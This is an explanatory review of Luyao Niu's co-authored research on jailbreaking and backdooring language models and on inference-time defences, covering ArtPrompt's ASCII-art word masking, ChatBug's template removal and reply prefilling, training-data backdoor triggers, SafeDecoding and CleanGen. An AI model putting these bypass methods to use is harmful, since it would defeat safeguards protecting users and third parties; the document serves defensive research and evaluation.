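# Luyao Niu's jailbreak and backdoor research and the robustness of safety training

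## Who is Luyao Niu, and what are safety training, jailbreaks and backdoors?

Luyao Niu is an engineering researcher at the University of Washington who has co-authored several papers on attacks against large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on defences against them. Most of the attacks target safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Many papers call this safety alignment, and it is a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples). After safety training, a model will normally refuse to explain how to build a weapon. Throughout this work, Niu and collaborators study how little an attacker has to change before the model stops refusing.

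### Niu's position and the five papers

Niu is an Assistant Teaching Professor in the University of Washington's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering (UW ECE), according to Niu's own web page and the department's *Faculty* page as of September 2026. Niu completed a PhD at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 2022, then joined UW's Network Security Lab as a postdoctoral researcher. Radha Poovendran, a former chair of UW ECE, leads the lab (Gillam, *UW ECE welcomes six new faculty members*, 2024). Niu's 2024 *Curriculum Vitae* still lists the postdoctoral post, but by January 2025 the department's *Core Faculty* page profiled Niu as a teacher of programming, signals, and sensors and circuits.

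Niu started working on language models fairly late. Niu's conference awards from 2018 to 2022 were for work on game theory in security and on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines). That background may explain why the language-model papers tend to state the attacker's goals and abilities before proposing anything.

Five of those papers bear on safety training:

- In February 2024 Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, proposed a way of choosing a model's first words that makes refusal more likely under attack. It appeared at ACL 2024, the main conference on computational linguistics.
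- In the same month Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ArtPrompt*, showed that pictures of words made out of text characters can get harmful requests past safety training. This too appeared at ACL 2024.
- In June 2024 Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, traced a weakness in eight models to the format in which chatbots receive conversations. It appeared at AAAI 2025, a general AI conference.
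- Also in June 2024 Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, described a defence for models that someone has tampered with during training. It appeared at EMNLP 2024, another language-processing conference.
- In February 2025 Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, measured the safety of reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and built a training set to improve it. It appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025.

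Fengqing Jiang, Zhangchen Xu and Poovendran co-authored all five papers. Niu is listed third or fourth on each, and *ArtPrompt* credits Jiang, Xu and Niu with equal contributions. No publication by Niu alone sets out a general position on safety training, so readers have to infer one from these joint papers and credit it to the group.

The group's interests are wider than this. The bibliography dblp also lists *Game of Trojans*, a 2024 paper on attackers who adapt to tools for detecting tampered models. The author page *Luyao Niu* in the ACL Anthology, an online library of language-processing papers, includes two papers from 2026. One is about models that forget during fine-tuning how to solve problems they had already solved. In the other, AI reviewers accepted fabricated research papers at rates of up to 82%.

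### How a model writes and how it learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate decoding rule then picks one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the rule picks a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Others draw at random from the few most probable ones.

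The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a reply of three tokens,

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already written, so the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. A reply that begins by agreeing to help will probably go on helping, because text that agrees and then refuses is rare. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives 90% probability to a first token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins an agreement. Greedy decoding then refuses every time. If a change of wording moves the split to 45% and 55%, greedy decoding agrees every time. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu and colleagues define the jailbreaker's task as finding the input that makes a reply with an agreeing opening as probable as possible.

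A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge amount of web text, which doesn't teach it to refuse requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the stage that normally follows, which combines some or all of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an instruction and a good response, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make each response more probable. When the instruction is harmful, the good response is a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences between rival responses. A second model learns to predict those preferences and scores new responses, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. If people prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Direct preference optimization learns from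 the same kind of preferences without the scoring model.

These methods all shift the model's probabilities on the training examples rather than writing a rule into it, and developers rely on that shift carrying over to requests the examples did not cover. It usually carries over to plain requests in new words, but this is much less certain for requests in an unfamiliar form.

A conversation reaches a chatbot's model as a single run of tokens. The chat template, which users never see, is the fixed format of special tokens that marks who is speaking. In *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues divide a prompt with one question into six parts, in order: a marker that opens a turn, a label for the user, the user's message, a marker that closes the turn, another opening marker, and a label for the assistant. The model's reply follows that last label. Fine-tuning examples use this format, so the model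 learns to refuse within it. But whoever runs an open model assembles the tokens themselves and doesn't have to follow the template.

### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model give an answer it has learned to refuse. It doesn't change the model. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for example by wrapping the request in a story. Others come from automated search, in which a program repeatedly alters a prompt and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. Searches that use the model's gradients (a calculation of how each change to the input would affect the output) need access to the weights. *ArtPrompt* only needs to send messages and read the replies, the same access an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot has.

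A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, and usually an attacker has planted it through the training data. Li and colleagues set out the steps in *CleanGen*. The attacker takes a small fraction of a fine-tuning set, adds the trigger (a few words or symbols) to those instructions, and swaps the proper responses for ones that serve the attacker. A developer then fine-tunes on the whole set, clean and poisoned examples together. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. Organizations that download a free model are exposed to this because they can get the weights but often cannot find out what data went into them. (The "usually" is there because some attacks set up a trigger through worked examples in the prompt, with no training at all.)

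Unlike someone who types a jailbreak to get a harmful answer, the person who triggers a backdoor may be an innocent user. Refusal may not help, because the result need not look like anything a model would refuse. The backdoors in the *CleanGen* experiments include one that favours a particular brand, one that slants the sentiment of replies and one that inserts unwanted code into programs. Ordinary testing will also miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. Both attacks still have to work through the model's token probabilities, so Niu and co-authors could build similar defences against them. *SafeDecoding* and *CleanGen* are both inference-time defences, meaning they operate while the model is in use, and each compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model before choosing a token.

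### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Deciding which answers are harmful is hard because a test can produce thousands of answers.

The simpler method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot", and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. The other method gives each answer to a judge, a second language model that labels it as harmful or not, or scores how harmful it is.

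In an invented example where the methods give different results, an attacker sends 100 harmful requests in a garbled form. Forty answers contain a stock refusal phrase, though three of these apologize and then help anyway. Of the other sixty, twenty give real help, thirty are confused or off topic, and ten refuse in words that are not on the list of phrases. Counting refusal phrases gives a success rate of 60%, while a judge that made no mistakes would give 23%. Most of the gap comes from the thirty confused or off-topic answers, which the phrase count treats as successes.

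Gaps like this occur in practice and can be larger. When Jiang and colleagues ran *ArtPrompt* against Meta's Llama-2 model for the *ChatBug* paper, the phrase count gave 73.1% and the judge gave 5.77%. Disguising a word to get past the safety training can also prevent the model from interpreting the question correctly. The model will then often write something harmless, which probably happened here.

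The papers also use the same name for different measures, so their percentages do not line up:

| Paper | Count of answers without a refusal phrase | Judgement of harm |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeDecoding*, Xu and colleagues | Yes, under the name "attack success rate" | GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 5; the paper gives the average |
| *ArtPrompt*, Jiang and colleagues | Yes, under the name "helpful rate" | GPT-4 scores from 1 to 5; only a 5 counts towards "attack success rate" |
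| *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues | Yes, as one of two attack success rates | Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe text, gives the other |
| *SafeChain*, Jiang and colleagues | Only in a trial of measuring methods | Llama Guard marks each answer safe or unsafe |

*CleanGen* needs a measure of its own, the share of replies that contain what the attacker planted.

How accurately a search for refusal phrases detects refusals depends on the answers being judged. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), a study of jailbreaks by tiny changes to the prompt, used this method, and a manual check of ten answers from each of eight models found it right in 74 of 80 cases. In *SafeChain*, Jiang and colleagues labelled answers from six reasoning models and found the method right only 70.2% of the time, against 88.2% for Llama Guard. Long reasoning gives a phrase search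 more chances to miss a refusal or to find one where there is none. Both methods may be less accurate than this, because these figures exclude 88 of the 360 answers, which the labellers could not classify.

So even the better judge was wrong on about one in eight clear cases. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, cites evidence that judge models have lasting biases, such as favouring certain formats, and that their reliability can drift over successive rounds of an attack. A judge's figure is still the better guide to how much harm an attack could do, but the phrase count is more useful for the narrower question of whether the attack stopped the model from refusing.

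### AdvBench and MT-Bench

Most of these measurements start from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and co-authors released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They wrote 50 harmful instructions, showed five at a time to a model without safety training, and had it produce ten more in each round. The final set has 520 instructions, on topics such as misinformation and help with crimes. *ChatBug* uses all of them. *ArtPrompt* uses 50, picked to avoid duplicates, which suggests that the full set contains a lot of repetition. With 50 requests, a single answer changes the result by two percentage points, so small differences in that paper mean little.

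Defences also need a test of helpfulness, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on AdvBench but be useless. Niu and co-authors mostly use MT-Bench, which Zheng and co-authors introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It has 80 questions with follow-ups, in eight categories including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. *GATEAU* (2024), a paper on training models to handle long texts, describes the usual scoring, in which GPT-4 marks each turn from 1 to 10 and the final score is the average. *CleanGen* uses only the first turn.

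MT-Bench scores are best compared within a single paper. A 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna, with no defence added, scores 6.70 in *SafeDecoding* and 6.28 in *ChatBug*. This 0.42 gap is larger than several of the helpfulness losses the papers attribute to defences. MT-Bench also contains ordinary questions, so it is a poor test of whether a model has started to refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous.

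### The view in brief

Together, the papers by Niu and co-authors suggest that a model's refusals depend on narrow features of the input, such as ordinary spelling and an intact chat template, and on the first few tokens of the reply. An attacker who changes those features can often get an answer that the model would refuse to give to a plain request. Models therefore need both safety training and protections that act at inference time, while the model is writing.

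## Does safety training depend on the form in which a request arrives?

In *ArtPrompt* and *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues, including Niu, changed only how harmful requests were presented, and models refused far less often in both cases. The cause is harder to establish, and some of the results do not fit the papers' own explanations.

### Words drawn as pictures

*ArtPrompt*, from 2024, starts with a hypothesis about training data. Developers teach refusal with examples in ordinary language, where the letters of a word spell out its meaning. But people can also write a word as ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. A large B built from asterisks is still a B to a human reader, though the asterisks mean nothing by themselves. Jiang and colleagues argue that safety training covers only text that models can interpret through its ordinary meaning, so a sensitive word in picture form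 may not set off a refusal. (Other researchers call the general problem mismatched generalization.)

They first checked whether models could read such pictures, using their own benchmark, the Vision-in-Text Challenge. One part has 8,424 drawings of single letters or digits in 234 styles of lettering. The other has 8,000 drawings of sequences of two to four characters. GPT-4 did best, but it read only 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences. Each prompt indicated whether the drawing showed a letter or a digit, so random guessing would score about 5.6% on single characters. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 1.01% and the largest 10.04%. Including worked examples in the prompt helped only a little, as did asking for step-by-step reasoning.

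The benchmark also gives partial credit, so a model that gets two characters out of three right scores 67% on that item. GPT-3.5 averaged over 50% on this measure, although it got almost no sequence entirely right. A partial reading can be enough for an attacker, because the rest of the request gives the model clues about the missing word.

*Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that models attend to what characters mean at the expense of the shape they form. The researchers drew 100 negative words using seven kinds of character and asked five models about the emotional tone of each image. GPT-4o was always right when the words were drawn with simple symbols, but it was right 4% of the time when they were drawn with small letters and never when they were drawn with positive words. The models received images rather than text, and the task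 did not involve refusal, so this supports only the first half of the *ArtPrompt* hypothesis.

Later models have made uneven progress at reading text pictures. In *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), models picked one of four labels for a picture. GPT-3.5 was right about 39% of the time, GPT-4o 75% and the newer GPT-5-mini 61%. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) set a harder task, with random strings of 7 to 15 characters. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't get a single string completely right. Neither test measured whether a model would refuse a request that contained such a picture.

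### The attack and its results

The attack replaces a word that would probably trigger a refusal with a picture of that word, and leaves the rest of the request in plain text. Jiang and colleagues tried it on five models with 50 AdvBench requests. The average success rate, counting only answers with the top harm score, was 52%, compared with 1% for the same requests in plain words.

That 52% comes from a setup in which the attacker can draw on several styles of lettering, which probably amounts to several tries per request. With a single style the average was 36%. The attack also did much better on some models than on others. This table sets the results of the stronger setup beside each model's score on single characters:

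| Model | Single characters read correctly | Answers without a refusal phrase | Answers with the top harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.01% | 68% | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 11.16% | 60% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.50% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 25.19% | 98% | 32% |

GPT-4 read the most characters and almost never refused, while Llama 2 read the fewest and refused about a third of the time. This is evidence against the explanation that models fail to refuse only because they cannot read the word. The evidence is weak, though, because the five models also differ in size and in how thoroughly their developers trained them to refuse.

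The attack works only if the model understands the request well enough to answer it. Llama 2 may often have failed to, which would help explain its low figure in the last column. Two older attacks, which search automatically for a prompt that works, succeeded more often than ArtPrompt on Llama 2, at rates of 36% and 22%. It isn't clear why GPT-4 rarely refused yet gave the most harmful kind of answer only a third of the time.

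### Reading a word without refusing it

Jiang and colleagues also ran the attack with lettering styles that models read badly, and it worked less well. The average success rate fell from 52% to 38%, and the share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 84% to 74%, though some of the extra refusals may only have been complaints that the picture was illegible. If poor reading were what defeats the refusal, the attack should have become stronger.

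In the paper's printed example, the model works through the picture, spells out the hidden word correctly, and then gives the harmful instructions. This is only one case, and the authors presumably chose it because the attack succeeded, but it shows that a model can read the word and fail to refuse in the same reply.

The most direct test of the explanation is a fine-tuning experiment. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single-character drawings and tested it on the other 40%. Its accuracy rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. They then repeated the attack with one style of lettering. The share of answers with the top harm score fell from 72% to 64%, or 4 fewer requests out of 50. Some of the remaining harm also became milder, with answers scoring 2 out of 5 rising from 6% to 12%.

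The authors take this as a sign that training on such text could reduce the vulnerability. They suggest that using it in pretraining and safety training might help more, but leave that for future work. Their interpretation is optimistic, because the drop of eight points could easily be chance. With 50 requests in each run, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points if the runs are treated as independent. Even if the drop is real, a sevenfold gain in reading such text removed only about a ninth of the most harmful answers.

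The experiment taught GPT-3.5 which letter a picture shows. It included no examples of refusing a request that contains a picture, and there was no particular reason for the model to learn to refuse such requests just by learning to read the pictures.

There are two complications. First, the model practised on single characters, but the attack uses whole words. If its errors were independent, a model with 71.54% accuracy on single characters would read a five-letter word correctly only about 19% of the time (0.7154⁵ ≈ 0.19). Context and clear lettering would raise that figure, but GPT-3.5 may still have misread many of the words. Second, the extra fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals overall and so hidden some of the benefit. A better experiment would first check that the model could read each hidden word, then compare its refusals before and after training on examples that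 pair such words with a refusal.

Research on models' internal activity makes this gap between reading and refusing more plausible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that judging a request harmful and refusing it correspond to two different patterns in that activity. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness judgement in place. If the same is true of words drawn as pictures, a model could read the word, judge the request harmful and still answer.

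### Requests outside the chat template

*ChatBug* changes the formatting around the request, which is possible because users don't have to follow the chat template that the model follows. Jiang and colleagues study two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker alters or omits the template's markers. In the second, the attacker writes past the end of the user's turn into the space reserved for the model's reply.

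They began by looking at probabilities. Let x be a harmful request inside the template, x′ the same request with the template removed, and y the opening of a harmful reply. The quantity of interest is

p(y | x′) / p(y | x)

Averaged over 50 requests, this ratio was around 10¹⁰, so removing the template made the harmful opening about ten billion times more probable. The ratio doesn't show how probable the opening became, however. If the template had held the probability down to 10⁻²⁰, this increase would bring it only to 10⁻¹⁰, and the model would still almost never write that opening. A few extreme cases can also dominate an average of ratios. Success rates on full answers are therefore more informative.

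Llama 3 answered 1.1% of the 520 AdvBench requests without a stock refusal when they were sent directly. This rose to 65.4% when the template was removed, and to 100% when the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply. The 100% figure comes from a version with five prepared openings for each request, but the best version with a single opening reached 98.3%. Writing the start of the reply also worked on Claude 3 Opus, raising the rate from 0.4% to 68.3%.

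The two kinds of departure probably exploit different weaknesses. Removing the template changes the form of the request. Writing the start of the reply leaves the request and the template unchanged, but prevents the model from generating its own first words. A reply that opens by agreeing tends to continue that way, a weakness that other researchers call shallow safety alignment. Jiang and colleagues attribute both results to chat templates, but the 100% figure is better evidence for the effect of a reply's opening than for the effect of the template.

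Anyone who runs an open model can use both attacks on it, but whether they can be used on a commercial model depends on the service. The researchers could not remove the template from Gemini or Claude because neither company's interface allowed it. They could remove it from GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud service, but not through OpenAI's own interface. A provider that applies the template itself can therefore block the first attack without changing the model.

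### Refusal under a different template

Jiang and colleagues also replaced a model's template with one designed for a different model. On Llama 3, this barely changed the rate of answers without a stock refusal, which was 1.3% with one substitute and 1.2% with another, against 1.1% for direct requests. If refusal depended on the exact tokens of the original template, replacing it should have raised the rate about as much as removing it. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe safety alignment as "transferable" between templates.

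Models vary a great deal in how well refusal carries over. The next table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase, using the higher result where the researchers tried two substitute templates.

| Model | Direct request | Template removed | Different template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.1% | 65.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 | 0.4% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Mistral | 24.0% | 65.2% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 5.6% | 90.6% | 52.3% |
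| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

Mistral refused more often with the wrong template than with its own, but on GPT-3.5, using a different template was as damaging to safety as using no template.

One possible explanation is that some models break an unfamiliar template into tokens they can't make sense of. Jiang and colleagues checked this using Vicuna, a further-trained version of Llama 2 with the same vocabulary. Both models split the substitute template into identical tokens, yet Vicuna's rate was 52.3% and Llama 2's was 5.6%. The researchers conclude that vocabulary can't be the cause and blame the templates instead. Fine-tuning seems at least as strong an explanation, because the two models share a starting point and differ mainly in their later training, which for Llama 2 focused heavily on safety.

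A different template still shows that a user has asked something and an assistant is about to answer. Without a template, the input is just text, and the model may continue it as it would have after pretraining. If this is right, Llama 3 learned to refuse in anything that looks like a conversation, whichever markers signal it. *ChatBug* does not test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the Llama and Mistral results better than the idea that refusal is tied to one exact format.

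A follow-up study by Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, supports the view that the template matters to refusal. They ran a harmful and a harmless request through each of six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, then copied internal values from the harmless run into the harmful one. Copying the values at the template tokens between the request and the reply pushed the models strongly towards complying. For most models, copying them at the request's own tokens had much less effect. Refusal therefore seems to depend mainly on information the model has gathered in the last few tokens before it replies.

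This may be compatible with the 1.3% figure for Llama 3, though the two seem to conflict. Any template puts some tokens between the request and the reply, and a well-trained model may gather the same information there whatever those tokens are. This is a guess, because Leong and colleagues tested each model only with its own template.

The eight models tested in *ChatBug* and the five tested in *ArtPrompt* all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

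### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Most of the *ChatBug* figures above count answers that contain no refusal phrase. For Llama 3, the main finding also holds under the stricter measure, which uses a judge model to label harmful answers. The judge labelled 50.0% of answers harmful with the template removed and up to 94.1% with the start of the reply supplied, but at most 1.5% with a different template.

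The measure matters much more when the attack disguises the request. When Jiang and colleagues tried ArtPrompt on Llama 2, the phrase count gave 73.1% but the judge gave only 5.77%. Further results suggest that Llama 2 often couldn't read the picture. Adding a generic agreeable opening to the reply eliminated stock refusals but raised the harmful share to only 15.77%. With an opening that restated the topic in plain words, the harmful share was 67.7%.

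When the researchers combined ArtPrompt with removal of the template, the judge labelled 94.0% of answers harmful. This result doesn't fit, because removing the template shouldn't make a picture easier to read. Perhaps Llama 2 could work out more of the hidden words than the 5.77% suggests, or the judge was wrong about many of the answers. The paper doesn't discuss this.

Other disguises produce the same gap. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 AdvBench requests into languages with little training data and gave them to Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase count, but in 2.7% by a judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers checked, 31 just translated the request back into English, as if that were the task.

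Each mistake of this kind makes an attack look stronger, because a false positive counts a failed attack as a success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that some test requests aren't really harmful, so answering them proves little. For ArtPrompt on Llama 2, the safest conclusion is that the picture usually prevented a refusal but much less often produced real help.

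Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the form of the request didn't change at all. They sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests in their original wording, 100 times each, with the ordinary amount of randomness in its choice of tokens. When they had asked only once, Llama 2 had refused all 50. Over 100 tries, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and for half of them the judge found at least one answer harmful. Small chances add up quickly. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

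1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, and some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the true figure may well be lower than half. Even so, for some requests, an attacker can get past a refusal by repeating the plain question, without putting it in an unusual form.

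## Can an inference-time defence make up for weak safety training?

A successful jailbreak usually leaves some chance that the model will refuse. SafeDecoding, the defence that Niu and co-authors proposed in 2024, raises that chance until the model is more likely to begin its response with a refusal than with compliance.

### Making refusals more probable

Xu and colleagues examined the token probabilities of open models under several jailbreaks. In their example, Vicuna's most probable first token under attack is "Sure", by a wide margin, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin refusals, are still among the top candidates. They take this as evidence that the model is somewhat aware of the attack. These rankings may only mean that safety training made those openings common after harmful requests and the attack didn't completely undo this.

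SafeDecoding needs a second model, called the expert. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on these examples, 72 at most, which took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because training on other people's text could change the expert's most likely first words so much that the two models would share few sensible candidates. SafeDecoding therefore depends on a short round of extra safety training and is not purely an inference-time defence.

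When a prompt arrives, both models compute probabilities for the next token. The software goes down the two ranked lists until they share at least five tokens, and it will choose only from those. Each candidate gets a score,

P = p_original + a(p_expert − p_original)

with a set to 3, and the software rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the original model gives "Sure" 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.30. Before rescaling, the scores are

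"Sure": 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15

"Sorry": 0.10 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.70

Greedy decoding now picks "Sorry", even though the expert alone would still have picked "Sure", because the rule triples whatever change the fine-tuning made. On a harmless question the two models should mostly agree, so there is little to triple and the scores stay close to the original probabilities.

SafeDecoding applies this rule only to the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest as usual. This saves time and makes the replies less cautious, but it relies on those two tokens to steer the rest of the reply.

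The defence worked very well on Vicuna, which had weak safety training. Under DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request inside an invented scenario, the share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 100% to 0%. Under GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients, it fell from 100% to 4%. The average harm scores GPT-4 gave the answers also dropped almost to the minimum, so the defence was not just adding apologies to harmful answers. Generating answers took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63.

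The expert by itself did much worse than SafeDecoding. It scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it tended to refuse harmless prompts too, and one attack still got past it 18% of the time, against 4% for SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues also had the expert classify prompts as harmful or harmless, but on Vicuna this stopped almost none of the DeepInception attacks.

The main weakness they report is that in 31 of 250 replies, the model refused at first and then complied. These cases, which they call rare, make up about one in eight replies. Counting refusal phrases classes them as refusals, which makes the defence look better than it is. This may have happened with Guanaco, another open model, whose defended answers under DeepInception had an average harm score of 2.54 out of 5 even though only 2% lacked a refusal phrase.

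SafeDecoding also did much less for Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The researchers had to change Dolphin's standing instructions to get refusals for the expert's training set. The defence reduced the share of plain AdvBench requests that Dolphin didn't refuse only from 90% to 66%, and DeepInception still succeeded every time by the phrase count. The method seems able to strengthen a weak tendency to refuse, but it can't do much for a model with almost none.

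### SafeDecoding against the ChatBug attacks

Four months later, the group tested SafeDecoding against attacks that change the chat template or write the start of the model's reply. Jiang and colleagues used Vicuna and compared SafeDecoding with other defences, including a self-reminder, which is an added instruction to behave responsibly, and adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks. The table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

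| Defence | Template removed | Different template | Stock agreeable opening | Opening tailored to the request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 52.3% | 98.5% | 90.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 3.8% | 78.8% | 70.4% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 75.4% | 5.0% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 1.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 6.02 |

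SafeDecoding worked well when the template was changed, but 75.4% of answers were not refusals when the template was removed, and 96.2% were not when the attacker supplied a stock opening. With the template removed, the judge model labelled 55.0% of the defended answers harmful, compared with 40.4% when Vicuna had no defence. With a tailored opening, it labelled 83.7% harmful, which means many of those replies must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful material.

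The decoding rule suggests why. If the attacker has already written the start of the reply, the two tokens that SafeDecoding controls come after the model has apparently agreed. The missing template probably causes a different problem. An expert trained on a few dozen ordinary examples may not refuse without the template either, and if both models give similar probabilities, the rule has little difference to triple.

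After twenty epochs of adversarial training, at most 5.8% of answers were not refusals, and the judge's highest figure was 6.4%. The MT-Bench score fell by 0.26, which Jiang and colleagues consider a significant loss, roughly the difference between the largest Llama 2 chat model and something below the smallest. But more safety training was still the better option in this test, because SafeDecoding lowered the score by more, 0.35, and protected the model far less.

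That comparison favours adversarial training because Jiang and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of attack they had trained on, using 60% of their attack examples for training and the other 40% for testing. The result shows that developers can fix a weakness they know about, but it gives little evidence about attacks that were not in the set. The training also worked unevenly against the known attacks. After five epochs, attacks that removed the template almost never worked, but attacks that used a different template still worked about a third of the time.

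### Replacing a backdoored model's tokens

SafeDecoding would be little use against backdoors whose planted content is nothing a model would refuse. CleanGen instead compares the suspect model, called the target, with a separate reference model. Li and colleagues had observed that when a trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's content much higher probability than a model without that backdoor does. For each token the target proposes, CleanGen computes

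s = p_target / p_reference

If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead. The target then carries on from there.

If the target model gives a brand name a probability of 0.80 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 80 and CleanGen replaces the name. If the next word gets 0.80 from the target and 0.20 from the reference model, the ratio is 4 and the word stays. Because no probability can exceed 1, any token with a reference probability above 5% has a ratio below 20 and always passes. Planted content made up entirely of fairly predictable words would therefore be hard to stop this way.

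Planted content can appear anywhere in a reply, so CleanGen has to check all of it. To save time, the target drafts four tokens and the reference model scores them in a single pass. If one is flagged, CleanGen throws away the rest of the draft. When each token has an independent probability q of being flagged, a draft of k tokens adds on average

(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ) / q

tokens to the reply. Li and colleagues measured q at 0.089, which gives about 3.5 usable tokens from a draft of four. Longer drafts need fewer checks but waste more tokens. In the experiments, replies took 1.30 times as long with drafts of four, 1.85 times with single tokens and 1.93 times with drafts of twenty.

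The next table shows how often the planted content appeared after each treatment. Pruning means deleting some of the model's weights.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted sentiment | 35% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| Inserted code | 45% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Favoured brand | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Chat model, single-turn conversation | 77% | 12% | 83% | 3% |
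| Chat model, multi-turn conversation | 65% | 76% | 21% | 2% |

CleanGen was effective against all five backdoor attacks and barely changed MT-Bench scores. Pruning worked in some cases but cut one model's MT-Bench score from 6.10 to 2.20.

The fine-tuning results matter beyond CleanGen, because more training on clean data is an obvious remedy for a model someone distrusts. This training cut one chat backdoor from 77% to 12%, but the other rose from 65% to 76%. The rise could be chance, but the training clearly didn't remove that backdoor. Someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't easily tell which result they had got.

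CleanGen assumes that the attacker has not also compromised the reference model. If both models had the same backdoor, they would give the planted tokens similar probabilities and the ratio would stay near 1. CleanGen still worked when the reference model had a different attacker's backdoor, keeping attack success rates at 5% or below in all six combinations tested. The assumption is reasonable if the two models come from separate sources, though poisoned text in a widely used public dataset could reach both. All five attacks were published before CleanGen, so none was designed to get around it.

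*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang, Xiong, Ramasubramanian, Poovendran and Li, 2024) describes a related attack in which poisoned worked examples in the prompt create the backdoor. Niu did not co-write the paper, and the attack corrupts a model's answers to reasoning problems rather than its refusals.

### Later decoding methods

Newer tests of SafeDecoding have been less favourable than the original ones. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, tried it on the open model Qwen2.5. It cut one attack's success rate from 64% to 2%, but reduced another's only from 96% to 82%. On Gemma 2 it was unusable because the model often ended its replies before giving any content.

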